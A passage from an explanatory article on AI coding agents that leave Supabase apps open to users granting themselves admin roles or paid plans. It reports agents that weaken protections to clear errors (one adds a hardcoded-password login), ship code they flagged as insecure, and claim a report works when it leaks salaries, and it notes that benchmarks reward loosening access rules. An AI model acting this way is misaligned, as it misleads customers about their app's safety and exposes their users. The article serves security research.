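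The 55.5% is a rough figure, because a repository normally contains the code but not the customer's chat with the agent. The researchers attributed only nine vulnerabilities to an unsafe instruction, and they explain that they could see such instructions only if the repository preserved them. Some of the 658 may therefore also have started with an unsafe request from a customer.

### What happened when agents repeated the work

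Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment on 70 of the vulnerabilities. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Seven other setups each changed one thing, and they ran every setup three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs. None of the prompts revealed which flaw the researchers were looking for.

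The agents reintroduced the flaw in 434 runs (25.8%). Hidden security rules accounted for 22 of the 70 vulnerabilities, or 66 runs per setup:

| Setup | Hidden rules: flaw returned | All types: flaw returned |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.2% | 25.7% |
| With a security skill | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 24.2% | 22.9% |
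| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 36.4% | 45.7% |
| Stronger model | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 40.9% | 39.5% |

The "ready for production" result is the most informative because the flaws appeared in 4 runs instead of 16, even though the phrase contains no security advice. The model must already have been able to apply most of these rules, but the short prompt didn't lead it to do so. Asking the agent to review its changes made no difference to hidden rules, perhaps because it was looking for broken features and there were none to find.

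Using a stronger model didn't consistently help either. The middle of the three models did much better than the weakest, but the strongest had the same rate as the middle one, 16 runs in 66. All three belong to one family, so the result doesn't rule out improvement in later models.

Detailed technical prompts made things worse. The researchers think, based on the logs, that the agent followed the specification more literally and relied less on its own judgment about security. This could easily happen with `profiles`. A customer who knows some of the vocabulary might write "create a profiles table with id, display_name, bio, role and plan, and let users update their own row", and an agent that followed this literally would let users change their own role and plan.

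In 90 of the 434 failing runs, across all types of flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a code comment instead of a fix. A note such as "restrict updates to `role` before launch" might be enough for a programmer, but a customer who can't read SQL may not understand it or see a problem, since the app works.

These results come from a small sample, and three runs on the same vulnerability aren't independent. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 22 hidden-rule cases, if any, involved a privileged column. The results support the general explanation, but they don't establish 24.2% as the chance that an agent will make `role` writable.

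### A safe table that gains a role column

A second explanation is that the rule was right when the agent wrote it. An own-row update policy and a table-level grant are all that the avatar-only `profiles` table in Supabase's guide needs, so an agent that copies them has made no mistake yet. The trouble starts with a later request:

| Customer's request | What the agent adds | Can users give themselves rights? |
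|---|---|---|
| "Let people sign up and add a photo" | `profiles` with an avatar, an own-row update policy and a table-level grant | no |
| "Give me an admin page" | a `role` column and a policy that lets administrators read invoices | yes, they can become administrators |
| "Charge for the advanced features" | a `plan` column and a payment page | yes, and they can take the paid plan |

`profiles` is a natural place for the new column because it already has one row per user, and the app already loads that row at sign-in. The agent can add the column with one line of SQL. The old grant and policy then cover it automatically, although neither appears in the new migration.

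This makes the flaw hard to see in review. The first migration is safe by itself, and the second contains a sensible column and a sensible policy on `invoices`. A human or AI reviewer has to read both together to check whether the old rule still suits the table.

AI-built apps go through many such changes in a short time. In Deng and colleagues' collection, the median time from first to last commit was just over eight days, and nearly two thirds of the apps had at least 25 commits.

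In the same study, 110 vulnerabilities (9.3%) came from agents applying a security requirement in one place but not in others. About two thirds of these were critical or high in severity. In the paper's example, an agent added a key check for a new group of endpoints but left 11 older ones without it. The `profiles` case is similar, because the new requirement that users may not write to `role` means changing a policy from an earlier request.

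In the repeat experiment, this type of flaw came back in 4 of 30 baseline runs, 1 of 30 runs with the security skill or the "ready for production" prompt, and 6 of 30 runs with the stronger model. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

None of this shows how many writable role columns were added to tables that already existed. Some tables have the column from the start, as in the marketplace prompt from RapidDev, which lists `role` among the first columns of `profiles`. Supabase migrations have dates in their file names, so researchers could use public repositories to count how often the own-row policy is older than the privileged column. If it usually is, agents should recheck a table's policies and grants every time they add a column. If the two are usually created together, better example code would help more.

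### Tests that reward a working page

A third explanation is that developers and customers judge coding agents by whether the app works. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) shows what this judgment leaves out, through a test in which every app must use Supabase.

The benchmark has 100 app descriptions, written the way a non-technical customer might write them. A model gets up to five hours to build each app. A second AI then tests the finished apps in a browser using 964 scripted tasks, such as signing up or publishing a post. An app passes a task if at least 90% of its steps succeed.

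One published example is a small social network called Zeeter. In one of its tasks, the tester signs up, changes the display name and bio in the profile settings, uploads a picture, and checks that the public profile shows the changes. An app that also let members change their own `role` would get full marks for this task.

Another Zeeter task is supposed to verify that a member can edit and delete "only their own post", but all eight steps use one account. The tester creates a post, edits it, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. Because the tester never tries to edit the post from another account, an app that let every member edit every post would also pass.

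The benchmark does test whether apps refuse some actions. In a third task, the tester signs out and checks that a visitor can't like a post, comment or follow anyone. The task has nine steps, and failing any one of them fails the task. But the tester only clicks through pages, and Ana's attack doesn't use a page. An app could pass by hiding the buttons even if its database accepted the same changes from anyone.

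Rules that are too strict do lower the score. Tran and colleagues found that, among failed tasks in apps that had started properly, 14.8% failed because the app blocked something it should have allowed, most often through a misconfigured row-level security policy. Another 20.4% involved faults with sign-up, login or getting the right role. Loosening a policy that might block a task can therefore raise a model's score, and the score does not reward tightening one. Tran and colleagues list security among the things they did not measure.

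The instructions to the models forbid disabling row-level security and ask for "appropriate" policies. They also rightly tell the model to confirm each payment with Stripe on the server and never to trust the browser about payments. Once the payment is confirmed, the model is told to update "user profiles and payment records". If it records the paid plan in `profiles` and also lets users update their own row, a user can skip Stripe and set the plan directly.

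Benchmark scores alone don't explain why a model behaves as it does. Linking them to its behavior would require evidence that AI companies train their models on scores like these, or that app builders choose models by them.

Deng and colleagues have more direct evidence that agents put working features first. They traced 100 vulnerabilities (8.4%) to agents that removed or weakened a protection to clear an error. When Supabase's login failed in one app, the agent added a second login route with a hardcoded password. This type of flaw came back in 13 of 27 baseline runs, the highest rate of any type they tested. An agent that answers a "permission denied" error on `profiles` by granting update on the whole table would be doing the same thing.

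Customers test in a similar way. AI Engineer's *Level Up Your Skills* (2026) describes a workshop in which Pedro Rodrigues, who works on AI tools at Supabase, asked Claude Code to add a report of average salaries by department to a staff app. The agent built it, tested the query and said that it worked. The report was correct for Julia in human resources, who may see everything. But when Rodrigues switched to Bob, the head of engineering, Bob could see the other departments' averages too. One department had a single employee, so its average was that person's salary. The fault was in a database view, not a role column, but both kinds of fault can stay hidden when somebody tests only with the owner's account, because that account doesn't show what other users can do.

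### What Supabase tells coding agents

If agents know the rules but don't apply them, reminding them should help. In April, Supabase (2026) released a skill of about 100 lines to do this, after seeing agents leave out row-level security, invent commands and rely on outdated training data.

The company first put the security advice in separate files, but agents often didn't open them. It then moved everything critical into the main file. In its tests, agents without the skill never searched Supabase's documentation, even though they could. An agent may therefore never read the documentation on column privileges unless the skill directs it there.

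The security checklist published at launch has six items, and none covers privileged columns. The closest item warns against using `user_metadata` for authorization, because users can edit it, and recommends `app_metadata` instead. An agent that applied the same reasoning to the `profiles` table would avoid the flaw. But the item is about login tokens, so an agent that stores the role in a table column could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply.

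The checklist has grown since then. A May copy in an online directory, titled *supabase*, has no example update policy. Tessl's August copy, also titled *supabase*, comes from OpenAI's plugin repository and adds one for signed-in users. The policy compares `auth.uid()` with the row's `user_id` under both USING and WITH CHECK.

An agent that applies this own-row update policy to a `profiles` table with a `role` column and a table-level grant creates the flaw while following the security checklist. The checklist is also wrong that omitting WITH CHECK would let a user transfer their row to another user, because Postgres would reuse the USING condition.

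Both copies also include instructions to write policies that match "the actual access model" and not to put the same `auth.uid()` test on every table. This is good advice, but it won't help an agent that restricts access only by row.

The skill can also miss this flaw when a column is added to an existing table. Before saving a migration, the agent is supposed to review the checklist again if its changes involve views, functions, triggers or storage. Adding a `role` column to `profiles` involves none of these. The agent also has to run Supabase's automatic advisors, but they don't check for this flaw.

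Supabase also publishes a prompt for developers to use when asking an AI assistant to write policies. The prompt requires the assistant to look at the tables first, which could reveal a column called `role`. But it allows only `CREATE POLICY` and `ALTER POLICY` statements, so the assistant can't add a column grant, a trigger or a separate roles table, even if it identifies the need for one. The prompt also discourages restrictive policies, which could override an older, looser rule.

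The assistant could still add a WITH CHECK condition that compares the new role with the stored one. But the same prompt recommends the wrapped form of `auth.uid()`, and if a select policy used that form, the condition would cause the infinite recursion error. The prompt also doesn't let the assistant create the security definer function that would fix this. The easiest way to make saving work again is to delete the condition that protected `role`.

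Third parties have partly addressed the problem. The audit skill on ClawHub includes a migration that drops the old self-update policy and installs a trigger to lock the role. The skill helps only people who install it and ask for an audit.

### Separate role tables in Lovable

A course from Platzi, an online school, teaches students to have Lovable create a separate table of roles linked to each user's id, which ordinary users can read but not edit. This is one of the safer designs, but customers who have never heard of the problem won't ask for it, so making it a standing instruction to the model would protect more people. Owners can check which design they have by looking for a `role` column in `profiles`.

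Keeping roles and profiles in one table is more convenient. In the forum thread *Managing Row Level Security when using a Roles table*, a developer using WeWeb, another app-building tool, had followed the recommended setup with separate tables and complained that a once-simple policy had become much more complex because it had to look up the role in another table. A function like `is_admin()` hides most of that complexity, but someone has to write it first. To get an admin page working quickly, an agent can add one column instead.

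### Do the instructions help?

Supabase tested its skill on six tasks, with another model judging whether the agent had completed each one. Some agents worked from memory, some had a connection to Supabase's tools, and some had both the tools and the skill:

| What the agent had | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 in Codex | GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
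| Memory only | 58% | 46% | 71% | 42% |
| Tools | 50% | 58% | 71% | 63% |
| Tools and skill | 67% | 71% | 88% | 71% |

Encouragingly, all four agents did best with the skill, but the test had only six tasks. Each task accounts for about 17 percentage points, so Opus 4.6 gained only about half a task over working from memory. Supabase calls these early results from a small sample.

In the one task the company describes in detail, the agent has to create a view that respects row-level security. The skill includes the exact setting for this, so the task tests whether agents follow a specific reminder. The result may not apply to a writable role column, because the skill has no reminder about that.

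Rodrigues tried a similar comparison live in the workshop, again with the salary report. With a short security skill loaded, the agent gave the view the right setting, which it had left out the first time. But an ordinary employee could still open the report because the practice app contained other deliberate faults.

The automated version of the test was also flawed, because the grading program failed the run with the skill and passed the run without it, although both had produced the right setting. AI Engineer points out that a faulty grader and a single run of each kind can't show whether the skill helped.

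The evidence is better for the security skill that Deng and colleagues tested. This skill, by a different author, Addy Osmani, covers web security in general. It reduced the number of runs in which hidden-rule flaws returned from 16 of 66 to 6. Even so, a builder whose customers create thousands of apps would still ship many flawed ones.

Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The VibeSec Reckoning* that instructions can't be the only safeguard. At the consultancy Thoughtworks, they took over a video tool that a marketing colleague had built with AI. While they worked on it, the AI recommended making a storage folder public and giving a service account far too much access. Somebody caught both mistakes. The team now loads a file of security rules into every session, but also wants automatic checks that block unsafe code whether or not the AI followed the rules.

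The evidence is one team's experience, but the argument suits this flaw because Postgres can list exactly which columns users may write to. An app builder could query that list after every database change and refuse to publish the app if the list had gained a column without approval. The check would have to run outside the agent's control, since an agent that can edit the approved list could add `role` to clear the error.

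Approval is harder to arrange. A programmer would understand the question "Should users be able to change `plan`?", but a customer might say yes, thinking of the upgrade button. The builder could instead ask, "Should people be able to give themselves the paid plan without paying?"

### Did people write the same policies before?

AI tools may have learned this from people. The Supabase newcomer who asked *Protected columns?* posted a policy that let users update their own rows in August 2022, going by the message's Discord id. That was about three months before ChatGPT came out and well before Lovable could generate a whole app.

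The newcomer's policy was called "Users can update their own profile." Supabase's current guide gives the same kind of policy the same name, including the full stop, so the newcomer may well have copied it from an earlier version of the documentation. Supabase says that most models were trained on plenty of Supabase code, which probably included many policies like this one. If so, an AI tool that writes this policy is repeating the standard example.

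The newcomer's table in the 2022 case had no role or plan column, though, so the case shows that people wrote the same policy but not that they put privileged columns under it. The 2012 attack on GitHub is better evidence that experienced programmers can let users write to fields they shouldn't control.

Nobody has measured whether AI tools make this mistake more often than people do. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of apps written by humans. They found broken access control in 64% of the AI-built apps, and their paper also prints OWASP's industry figure of 3.74%. They warn against comparing the two directly, because the studies covered different kinds of apps and looked for flaws in different ways. Their four AI audits per app, followed by human checks, will find problems that a lighter test would miss.

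To compare AI builders fairly with human developers, researchers would give both the same app description, then sign in to each finished app as an ordinary user and try to change `role`. The human group should include beginners as well as professionals, since many Lovable users would otherwise have hired somebody, used a template or built nothing.

Even if the rates were equal, AI builders would produce far more flawed apps. Deng and colleagues cite more than 100,000 new Lovable projects a day in early 2026. The people who see the code also differ. The newcomer in 2022 had written the policy, noticed that it might allow too much and asked for help before anyone pointed out a problem. A Lovable customer sees the same policy as a block of SQL in a chat window, next to a button to approve it.
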